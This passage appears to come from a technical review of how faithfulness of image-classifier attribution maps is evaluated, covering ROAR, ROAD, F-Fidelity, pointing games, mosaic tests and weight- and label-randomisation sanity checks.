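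SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better, although they differ little from SmoothGrad. All three compute gradients g₁, g₂ and so on for 15 noisy copies of the image and then combine them:

SmoothGrad = mean(gⱼ)

SmoothGrad-Squared = mean(gⱼ²)

VarGrad = mean(gⱼ²) − mean(gⱼ)²

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give almost the same map when the mean gradient is close to zero, which Hooker and colleagues found was often roughly the case. They could not explain why the two methods did so well. Squaring the basic methods' scores without averaging over noisy copies made them only slightly better than random. They also noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

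Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) applied the test to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They masked the supposedly important words, retrained the model, and repeated the process, using four importance measures, eight datasets and two kinds of language model. The measures that looked faithful varied with the model and the task, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found much the same pattern on all three image datasets.

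Researchers still use ROAR to prove the quality of their explanation methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (May 2026), for example, reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, fell to about 30 per cent once its method had removed half the pixels. This was the steepest fall in the comparison, and the paper takes this to show that its method most accurately identifies the features behind the model's decisions. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible criteria of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift.

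### A different model

ROAR remains open to the objection from Gevaert and colleagues that a retrained network is no longer the one the explanations describe. Hooker and colleagues had acknowledged this and defended ROAR by interpreting each possible result. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, either the original network did not use those pixels, and ROAR is right to score the explanation lower, or other pixels contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues expected accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy of duplicated information was removed, which is partly why they tested several levels of removal.

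This defence fails for a model that uses only one of the copies. Suppose features A and D always agree and the model uses only A. A correct explanation ranks A first, but when A is removed, the retrained model uses D instead and its accuracy does not change. A random ranking removes both features from some inputs, so it scores better than the correct explanation. Hooker and colleagues describe this failure for decision stumps, which are tiny rule-based models, and advise anyone using ROAR on them to recompute the explanations after every retraining. They thought deep networks were safe because a network lets every feature contribute to its prediction. Cai and colleagues reply that a trained network is not guaranteed to use all the informative features, or to use them in proportion to their real value. In their view, ROAR tests whether an explanation finds everything relevant to the task,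 which is a question about the data.

The artificial example with 16 features has the same difficulty. All the features share the noise η, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel noise in the other four. In the simplest case, one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, and the best model subtracts the second from the first. Deleting the noise feature ruins that model's predictions, so an explanation that ranks the feature as important is correct about the model. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with each other, so the other 12 become dispensable. The ranking that Hooker and colleagues called the worst possible is therefore the least useful for finding which features carry information about the label, but it may describe the original model quite well.

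### What the shape of the gap gives away

A retrained network can also learn from the outline of what is missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. Let C be the class, M the mask recording which pixels the tester removed, and x′ the altered image. The more information x′ holds about C, the more accurate a retrained network can usually be, so ROAR rewards explanations that make I(x′; C) small. Rong and colleagues split this quantity into three parts:

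I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

- I(C; x′ | M) is the class information in the surviving pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure.
- I(C; M) is the class information in the mask itself.
- I(C; M | x′) is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the gap is plainly visible, the mask adds nothing and this term is zero.

One example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If both positions are equally common, the class carries one bit of information. A perfect explanation marks the object, so ROAR covers the object with a grey patch and leaves only plain background. The remaining pixels hold 0 bits about the class, but the position of the patch holds 1 bit. The total subtracts whatever the filler hides of that bit, which is nothing here because the patch is visible, so it comes to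 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The retrained network can therefore use the patch to classify every picture correctly. ROAR gives better scores when removing the marked pixels lowers accuracy, so the perfect explanation gets the worst possible score. If the filler blended invisibly into the background, the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the perfect explanation would get the best score because the network could only guess.

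Rong and colleagues found that the masks leak a lot of information about the class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, without pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with about 85 per cent for a network trained on the full pictures. A separate small network could distinguish the mean-colour filler from original pixels with almost no errors, so a network can recover the masks from the altered images.

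Explanation methods can also exploit this leak. If the tester keeps the top-ranked pixels, a method that ranks the bottom of the picture highest for one class and the top highest for the other will score perfectly without explaining anything. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had already described this problem in methods that train one network to select features for another, where the selection can encode the prediction. Its proposed detector, EVAL-X, trains a separate model to predict the class from any subset of the features. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that encode the predicted label and still get past this detector, including one kind that needs nothing from the model except its predicted labels.

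Rong and colleagues tried to stop the leak by making the filler hard to detect. They set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels were also missing, they solved the resulting system of linear equations for all the missing pixels at once. They then added a little random noise to prevent a network from detecting the averaging.

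To see whether this helped, they ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared on CIFAR-10 | Mean colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
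| Most important first against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the better filler, retraining hardly changed the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step and called the resulting method ROAD (RemOve And Debias). Evaluating Integrated Gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. ROAD also tests the same network that the explanations describe, so it avoids the objection about testing a different model.

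The evidence for ROAD is weaker on larger pictures. On Food 101, rankings with and without retraining still agreed well, but rankings from the two orders of removal did not. Without retraining, which is how ROAD is run, the correlation between the two orders was 0.32 when removed pixels were filled with the mean colour and −0.03 when they were filled with neighbour averages. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods scored close together on that dataset, so small differences could change their ranking, and that the two orders may measure different qualities of an explanation. These points are reasonable, but they also weaken the CIFAR-10 result, because agreement between the two orders was the main evidence that ROAD had fixed a problem. Cai and colleagues also object that ROAD's filler differs from the baseline used by methods such as Integrated Gradients, so the test checks something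 different from what those methods measure.

Other researchers keep some training but make it independent of the explanations. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a network once on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. They then remove a random selection of the parts that an explanation ranks highly, never removing more than was removed during fine-tuning. Because the training masks don't depend on any explanation, the network cannot learn from them to infer the label from which parts an explanation removes. To check the test, Zheng and colleagues degraded an explanation method with increasing amounts of noise, which gave them versions with a known order from best to worst. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests on images, text and time series. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar approach for text, after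 finding that the repeated masking and retraining of Madsen and colleagues probably leaks the correct label. It builds masking into the fine-tuning of the language model itself, so the model being tested is the same one being explained.

### Negative scores

Many attribution methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes pixels in order from highest score to lowest, so it removes the most negative ones last. Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue and argue that it explains why respected methods do worse than random.

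Pixels with negative scores can hold a lot of information because classes share features. In handwritten digits, part of a 9 looks like a 4, and an explanation of the answer "9" may score that part negatively. Suppose a feature appears in 30 pictures of class P and 70 of class Q, and counts as evidence for Q. Before removal, a network should give P a probability of 30 per cent when the feature is present. ROAR then removes the feature from the pictures of Q, where its score is positive, and leaves it in the pictures of P, where its score is negative. The feature now appears only in P, so a retrained network can give P a probability of 100 per cent when it is present. Cai and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, removal makes such shared features more informative than in the original data.

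A feature can raise the network's raw score for the right class and still get a negative score in an explanation. Classifiers use a function called softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities, and the probability of each class depends on the scores of all the others. Suppose the right class is "kite", and without some feature the picture has raw scores of 2 for "kite" and 0 for "bird". Softmax gives "kite" a probability of 0.88. If the feature adds 1 to "kite" and 2 to "bird", the scores become 3 and 2, and the probability of "kite" falls to 0.73. An explanation of the probability will correctly give this feature a negative score. Negative scores for pixels on the object therefore don't prove that an explanation is bad.

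One remedy is to rank pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the highest-ranked pixels, removing the others and retraining. High accuracy then counts as a good result. They tried both versions of the test on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and STL10, another collection of everyday objects. In every row of the table, the retrained networks received 10 per cent of the pixels.

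| Pixels left in the image | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, lowest-ranked | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| MNIST, highest-ranked | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, lowest-ranked | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, highest-ranked | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL10, lowest-ranked | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
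| STL10, highest-ranked | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

Integrated Gradients ranks last on MNIST when the tester removes its top pixels. In the reversed test, where the tester keeps those pixels, it ranks first on MNIST and on the other two datasets. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of the reversed test, because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to win.

The table also shows that on CIFAR-10 and STL10, the pixels that the gradient and SmoothGrad ranked lowest supported slightly higher accuracy than the pixels they ranked highest. Both sets did better than random pixels, so a method can score well when the tester keeps its top pixels, even if it ranks less useful pixels above more useful ones. Some of the accuracy may come from the shape of the mask, since the analysis by Rong and colleagues also applies when the tester keeps the top pixels. Comparing the highest-ranked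 pixels with the lowest-ranked ones is a more demanding test, which Cai and colleagues suggest for future work. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) had already used such a comparison, called DiffROAR, to test gradients. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes designed to fool them, did considerably better on it than standard networks.

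To bring the test closer to the original network, Cai and colleagues replaced full retraining with fine-tuning. Their test, KAFT (keep and fine-tune), starts from the original network's weights and continues training on a fifth of the altered images. A faster version, KAFT-C, freezes the layers that extract features and adjusts only the last layer, which turns those features into class scores. It uses a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training rounds, so it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because this training changes so little of the network, the class scores still depend mostly on the features the network already extracted from images.

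KAFT-C also ranked Integrated Gradients first on all three small datasets. On ImageNet, though, the method failed with a newer network called SwinT. Keeping its top 10 per cent of pixels gave an accuracy of 9.92 per cent, compared with 8.01 for random pixels and 27.32 for SmoothGrad. Cai and colleagues blamed the method and gave a possible reason. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero because their effects cancel at every point on the straight path from baseline to input. This may well be right. But Cai and colleagues had used the theory behind Integrated Gradients to support the test on the small datasets, so someone who doubted KAFT-C could take the SwinT result as evidence against the test instead of the method.

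Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, but thought this a poor way to tell methods apart because most scored in a narrow range. They concluded that finding pixels worth keeping is easier than finding those whose removal does the most damage. The two tests also ranked the methods differently. On ImageNet, VarGrad on plain gradients was the best method when they removed its top pixels. When they kept its top 10 per cent instead, it was the worst, with an accuracy of 53.38 per cent against 63.60 for random pixels and 70.38 for Integrated Gradients.

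Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed two kinds of score. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce only positive numbers, so the sign issue affects only the basic methods. In their view, this made ROAR look better at separating methods than it is. The sign issue explains part of the gap. If it explained all of it, squaring the basic methods' scores should have brought them close to SmoothGrad-Squared, but it made them only slightly better than random. Something else must have lowered accuracy on ImageNet to about 10 per cent.

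### Blurred maps and random rectangles

A likely explanation, given by Song, Cha and Seo (2026) in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, is that ROAR favours removal in solid patches. They compared two uninformative controls on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One removed randomly scattered pixels, as Hooker and colleagues had done, and the other removed one randomly placed rectangle. The table gives the percentage accuracy after retraining.

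| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can infer most of a picture from a tenth of its pixels if they are scattered across it. Removing a solid block leaves no neighbouring pixels from which to infer the missing area. At 90 per cent removal, a rectangle chosen without any information about the model or the bird reduced accuracy to 5.33 per cent. The best methods in the original ROAR experiment reached 5.2 per cent on Birdsnap, a different collection of bird photographs. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but the similarity shows how low a score can go without any explanation.

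Song and colleagues also prove that a map can lose all its information about the model and get a better ROAR score. Their example has two features, X₁ and X₂, each an independent fair coin flip worth 0 or 1. The label Y is equal to X₁, so X₂ is useless for predicting it. Let Z be the feature that the model relies on, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A faithful explanation gives the scores (2, 1) if Z = 1 and (1, 2) if Z = 2. ROAR removes the higher-scoring half of the features:

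- If Z = 1, the altered input is (0, X₂). It holds no information about Y, so a retrained model can only guess and is right 50 per cent of the time.
- If Z = 2, the altered input is (X₁, 0). It still contains the answer, so a retrained model is right 100 per cent of the time.

The average accuracy is 75 per cent. Suppose we replace the first score with the sum of the two scores, and the second with that sum minus a small number ε. Since 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 are both 3, the new scores are (3, 3 − ε) whichever feature the model relies on. ROAR then always removes X₁, and accuracy is always 50 per cent, which ROAR counts as a better score because accuracy is lower. Yet the new map is identical for every model, so it provides no information about any of them. The faithful explanation scored worse because it correctly gave the useless feature the higher score when a model relied on it.

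The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, makes the point more general. Transforming an attribution map without consulting the model cannot add information about the model. Song and colleagues applied two such transformations to real maps, a Gaussian blur and max-pooling (which replaces each value with the largest value nearby). They used nine kinds of map (including random pixels and a Sobel filter), three datasets and three levels of removal, giving 81 comparisons for each transformation.

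| Test | Max-pooling improved the score | Blurring improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The improvements were largest on CUB-200, and some were small. Grad-CAM gave mixed results, probably because its maps are already coarse. ROAD did no better than ROAR, because hiding the edge of a gap does not restore the content that a solid gap removes. Song and colleagues also measured how patchy each method's masks were without added blurring. A straight line fitted to this measure accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of removal. Much of a ROAR ranking could therefore be predicted from how patchy the masks were.

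A defender of ROAR could argue that blurring sometimes makes an attribution map more accurate, but this would not explain why the random rectangle, which has no underlying signal to recover, also scores very well. Averaging a noisy map over neighbouring pixels might give a better estimate of which regions matter, just as blurring a grainy photograph can make a face easier to recognise. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because blurring can help in this way without adding information.

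Song and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a measure of how patchy the masks are beside every ROAR or ROAD score, rather than abandon the tests. Their rectangle experiment also suggests a stricter control, which is to remove a solid patch in a random place instead of scattered random pixels. Hooker and colleagues reported that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared beat scattered random pixel removal, but those methods tend to remove whole objects, and a solid patch would have been much harder to beat.

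## Checking whether the explanation points at the object

Localisation tests check whether an attribution map falls inside the outline of the right object. Many photo collections come with outlines that people drew around the objects. The tests don't require deletion or retraining.

### The pointing game

The simplest version is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The tester picks a class that appears in the picture, such as "dog", computes the map for that class and finds its highest point. If the point lies on any dog in the picture, the map scores a hit. Each class gets an accuracy of

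hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the average over classes. Zhang and colleagues used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has boxes around its objects, and about 40,000 from MS COCO, which has traced outlines. They allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, because one of the methods produced maps only seven pixels across.

"Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop" introduced the pointing game to measure how well a map picks out one object in a crowded scene, as part of a larger aim of using classifiers to find objects. Later researchers adopted the game for a different purpose, comparing explanation methods.

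Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, replaced the single highest point with the whole map. Their energy-based pointing game measures

attribution inside the box / attribution in the whole picture.

A third kind of score, called intersection over union, measures overlap. The tester marks every pixel above some threshold as highlighted, then divides the area that is both highlighted and inside the outline by the total area that is highlighted, inside the outline, or both.

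The three scores can disagree. Suppose a picture is divided into a 3 by 3 grid, and the object's box covers the four cells in the top left corner. Three maps each distribute 20 units of attribution across the grid. The overlap score counts a cell as highlighted if it has more than the average of 2.2 units.

| Map | Four cells inside the box | Five cells outside | Pointing game | Share inside | Overlap |
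|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Hit | 80% | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Miss | 60% | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| C | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Hit | 25% | 1/9 = 0.11 |

Map B has by far the best overlap but is the only map that misses in the pointing game. Map C hits, although three quarters of its attribution lies off the object.

Zhang and colleagues found this disagreement when testing their own method, Excitation Backprop, which passes a probability down through a network's positive connections. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, using the GoogleNet network, the contrastive version scored 85.1 per cent and the plain version 79.3. The researchers then used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet pictures, counting an error when a box overlapped too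 little with the annotated one. The contrastive version's error rate was 57.0 per cent and the plain version's was 38.7. The contrastive map usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object, while maps that cover the whole object score better on overlap. If a network recognises elephants by their trunks, a faithful map will therefore score poorly.

Even the rule for ties can affect the results. Quantus, a widely used software package, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies on the object. LIME and KernelSHAP (an approximation of SHAP) often give a whole patch of the image a single score, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that choosing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of these methods' advantage.

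### The horse and the copyright tag

All these scores count the outlined object as the right answer. This assumes that the model relies on the same part of the image as a person would, so the scores measure plausibility. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) openly describes the pointing game as a test of agreement with a human user. *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for attribution maps, is less careful and describes highlighting what influences the model and matching human reasoning as if they were a single goal.

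*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises a picture's local patches as statistics and feeds them to a linear model. The two recognised horses in PASCAL VOC almost equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

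The LRP map for the network marked the horse. For the Fisher vector classifier, almost all the relevance fell on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of the picture, which was a useful clue to the class in this collection. When Bach and colleagues removed the tag from a picture, the Fisher vector map changed completely, while the network's map hardly changed. The average Fisher vector map over many horse pictures also had a bright bottom left corner. They concluded that the Fisher vector classifier would do considerably worse on horses without the tag.

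The pointing game counts the map that exposed this fault as a miss, because the map's highest point lies outside the box around the horse. A useless explanation method that returned the deep network's map for the Fisher vector classifier would score a hit, because that map marks the horse, even though it describes a different model.

Bach and colleagues used a very similar measurement to judge the classifiers instead of the explanations:

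μ = average relevance per pixel outside the box / average relevance per pixel inside the box

Bach and colleagues interpreted a high μ as a sign that the classifier relied on context. The Fisher vector classifier had high values for boats and aeroplanes, where it used the water and the sky, and low values for bicycles and cars. This interpretation assumes that the map is faithful, while the pointing game assumes that the model relies on the object, and a single measurement of where the attribution falls cannot check both assumptions. An ablation test gave some independent support for the maps by showing that LRP ranked image regions better than chance, but that test also depends on an assumption about the effect of removing regions.

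Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) use the pointing game in *Ablation Path Saliency* but warn that its misses may be the most informative cases, because they can show a classifier using something unexpected. They still expect a good method to score near the best existing ones, arguing that if several methods often point at the object, the classifier probably does rely on it much of the time. This is a reasonable argument for distrusting a method with a very low score, but it can't justify ranking methods near the top. Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 90 per cent of pictures and on the background in the rest. A perfectly faithful method would score about 90 per cent, while a method that always marked the object would score 100 per cent.

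### Always pointing at the centre

Zhang and colleagues included a control that always points at the centre of the image. The table gives pointing-game accuracy in per cent. An image counted as difficult if objects of the chosen class covered less than a quarter of it and at least one other class was present. CNN-S is an improved version of AlexNet.

| Source of the point | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
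|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP, CNN-S | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| LRP, GoogleNet | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient, GoogleNet | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop, GoogleNet | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

On PASCAL VOC, pointing at the centre of the picture beat LRP on CNN-S, and the gradient beat the centre by less than ten points on GoogleNet. Sagemüller and Verdier found much the same with a newer network, ResNet50, on 1,000 pictures each from VOC and COCO. The centre scored 70.9 per cent on VOC and 26.0 on COCO, while Grad-CAM scored 90.5 and 57.1. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, also found the centre surprisingly accurate on ImageNet.

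Geometry explains part of this. A box more than half as wide and more than half as tall as the picture covers the centre wherever it is placed, even if it fills only slightly more than a quarter of the picture. The difficult subset excludes all boxes of this size, yet pointing at the centre still scored 42.6 per cent on VOC, presumably because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. It does much worse on COCO, where scenes are busier and objects are marked by outlines that are tighter than boxes.

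The energy-based version also needs a control, because a map that spread its attribution evenly would score the box's share of the picture's area. Wang and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet pictures, leaving out any in which the object filled more than half the picture, so an even map could score at most 50 per cent. Score-CAM scored 63.7 per cent. The gradient scored 41.3 per cent and RISE 36.3 per cent, but we can't tell whether either did better than an even map without knowing the average box size.

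A score below the centre's does not prove that an explanation is bad, because the position of a single peak can depend on small details of processing. Sagemüller and Verdier's method smooths its maps, which sometimes pushed the peak to the edge of the picture. On 100 VOC pictures, one version scored 52.4 per cent, compared with 71.4 for the centre. When they suppressed the values near the edges and changed nothing else, its score rose to 76.4, although this correction used no information about the classifier.

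### Chest X-rays

Location matters in hospitals because a doctor may use the map to find the problem. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven explanation methods on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, or a support device like a tube. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference answer. To provide a human benchmark for the maps, a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each.

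The researchers measured both overlap and hit rate, also called the pointing game. To avoid penalising the maps for wrong diagnoses, they counted only X-rays on which the networks had correctly detected the finding. Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network was generally the best combination, but its hit rate was on average 29.4 per cent worse than the radiologists', with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 15.0 to 43.2. It was significantly worse on seven of the ten findings and significantly better on none. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 65.9 per cent. The maps did significantly better than the radiologists on overlap for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

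Given these results, a doctor who relied on the maps to locate a lesion would be misled much more often than one who asked a colleague. This is true whether the errors come from the network or from Grad-CAM.

We can learn much less about faithfulness from the study. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the networks or Grad-CAM were to blame when a map missed. For example, the networks were excellent at detecting support devices, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the maps hit the device only 35.7 per cent of the time. The networks may have used the device while Grad-CAM marked the wrong place, or they may have recognised patients with devices from something else in the X-ray, which Grad-CAM correctly marked. Grad-CAM was weakest on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. This could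 be because its grid is coarse, or because the networks needed only one of several lesions to reach their answer.

Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident. This fits the idea that confident networks rely more on the finding itself, but it could equally mean that obvious findings are easier to detect and to mark.

### Mosaics of several pictures

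One way to depend less on human outlines is to join several pictures into a mosaic and ask about the class of just one. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used 2 by 2 mosaics in a test called the grid pointing game, or GridPG. They chose pictures that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, each from a different class. The score for cell i is

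Lᵢ = positive attribution in cell i / positive attribution in the whole mosaic

An ideal map scores 1, and a map that spreads its attribution evenly over n × n cells scores 1/n², which is 0.25 here.

The mosaic fixes two of the earlier problems. Four cells meet at the centre of the picture, so a map gains no advantage by marking the centre. Context inside the correct cell also counts as correct. If the horse photograph with the copyright tag were one of the cells, a map for "horse" that marked the tag would get full credit.

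But the network still receives the whole mosaic, so it can use the wrong cell. Rao and colleagues show a mosaic with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network had classified each picture correctly on its own, but in the mosaic the second dog's features affected the score for the first dog's breed. A map that marks both dogs is therefore faithful to the network, yet it scores lower on the test. Researchers still use the test. *How to Probe* (2025), for example, reports both GridPG and the energy-based pointing game.

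Rao and colleagues dealt with this problem by changing the network. In their test DiFull (short for "fully disconnected"), each cell passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. No pixel in one cell can affect the score for another, so any attribution outside the right cell is certainly wrong. A milder version, DiPart, separates only the final classifiers, so a little information can still leak across cell borders. They also put two pictures of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

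They computed 2,000 maps per method for each test, on two networks called VGG11 and ResNet18:

- **Gradient-based methods**, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did badly on GridPG when they explained the network down to its pixels. Positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. On DiFull they were nearly perfect.
- **Grad-CAM** did well on GridPG but worse on DiFull, where it marked both pictures of the repeated class even though only one could affect the score. It averages the gradient over the whole picture to get one weight per detected pattern, so it cannot distinguish one place where a pattern occurs from another.
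- **Occlusion** did well on DiFull, because covering a disconnected cell leaves the score unchanged.
- **RISE** did poorly on both, because its random masks cover pixels in several cells at once and share the credit among them.

The near-perfect scores of the gradient-based methods are weaker evidence than they seem, because these methods pass DiFull by construction. If a pixel cannot affect an output of the network, the gradient of that output with respect to the pixel is exactly zero. The test also ignores how attribution is distributed within a cell. A fake method that coloured the right cell evenly would get a perfect score without using the network, and Rao and colleagues state that their tests cannot evaluate attributions inside the right cell. Evaluating those requires knowing which features inside the picture matter, so other researchers plant such features deliberately.

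Grad-CAM normally explains only the last stage of a network, where the detected patterns already correspond roughly to objects. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients at the same stage, it located the right cell of the mosaic about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in localisation tests therefore comes from explaining less of the network, so comparing methods applied at different stages is unfair.

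Blurring also helped on GridPG. On VGG11, heavily blurred Integrated Gradients maps computed at the pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last stage. Rao and colleagues explain that nearby positive and negative attributions cancel out, leaving the net contribution of each region. Their results give this explanation some support over an artefact like the one in ROAR, where blurring improved scores without adding any information about the model. If blurring automatically raised the score of any map, it should have helped the gradient multiplied by the input on ResNet18, but it did not.

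### Maps that ignore the class

Localisation tests are most convincing when they check whether a map depends on the class being explained. Gu and Tresp point out that gradient maps, deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation produce nearly the same map for every class. In a photograph of a car beside a bicycle, such a method marks the same pixels for "car" as for "bicycle". The map's highest point stays in one place, so if the two objects' boxes do not overlap, the method can hit at most one of them.

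Any method that returns the same map for all four classes in a mosaic has an average score of exactly 0.25, because the four scores are shares of one map and must add up to 1. A detailed drawing of all four objects therefore scores no better than a plain grey square. DiFull cannot detect this insensitivity to class, because each class score is connected to only one cell, and Guided Backpropagation passes DiFull easily.

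Zhang and colleagues' results with contrastive maps suggest that this fault causes many of the misses in the ordinary pointing game. On the difficult VOC pictures with GoogleNet, subtracting the map for "not this class" raised the accuracy of deconvolution from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent and that of Excitation Backprop from 60.4 to 72.3. The network and the pictures were the same, so the improvement came from removing evidence that the classes shared.

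Similar maps for two classes are a fault in the explanation method only if the network uses different evidence for each class. Wang and colleagues describe a picture labelled "bicycle" that a network classified as "person". They attribute this to the training data, in which most bicycle pictures also contained a person. If a network had learnt to recognise both classes by the rider, a faithful method would mark the rider for both. A tester can check for this by covering each object in turn and seeing which class scores fall.

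## Randomising the model and checking that the explanation changes

Some explanation methods produce nearly the same map for every class. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether some also produce nearly the same map for every network, trained or not. Such a map could not help anyone debug a model. In their tests, they destroyed what a network had learned, made a new map for the same picture and compared it with the original map.

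### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

In the weight test, the tester computes a map explaining a trained network's output, then replaces the weights in the top layer, nearest the output, with random numbers and computes the map again. The tester repeats this one layer at a time until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this to Inception v3 in 17 stages, and to smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the rest intact.

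In the label test, the tester shuffles the training labels and trains a second network of the same design until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. On new pictures, this network does no better than guessing. If the two networks' maps look alike, the method cannot be explaining how pictures relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an explanation of a CT scan that stays the same after diagnoses are assigned at random, which would explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

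They compared the maps using rank correlation, both with and without the signs of the attributions. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel. In the weight test, these two methods' maps did not change, however much of the network was randomised. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation map changed but still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so an analyst could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

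Grad-CAM passed less clearly than this summary suggests. When Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity on Inception v3 with SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to their originals as the two failed methods' maps did to theirs.

The maps that survived scrambling looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model at all. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks, using a network with one 3 by 3 filter w, a layer of ReLU units and a sum over the whole picture. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

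Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1,

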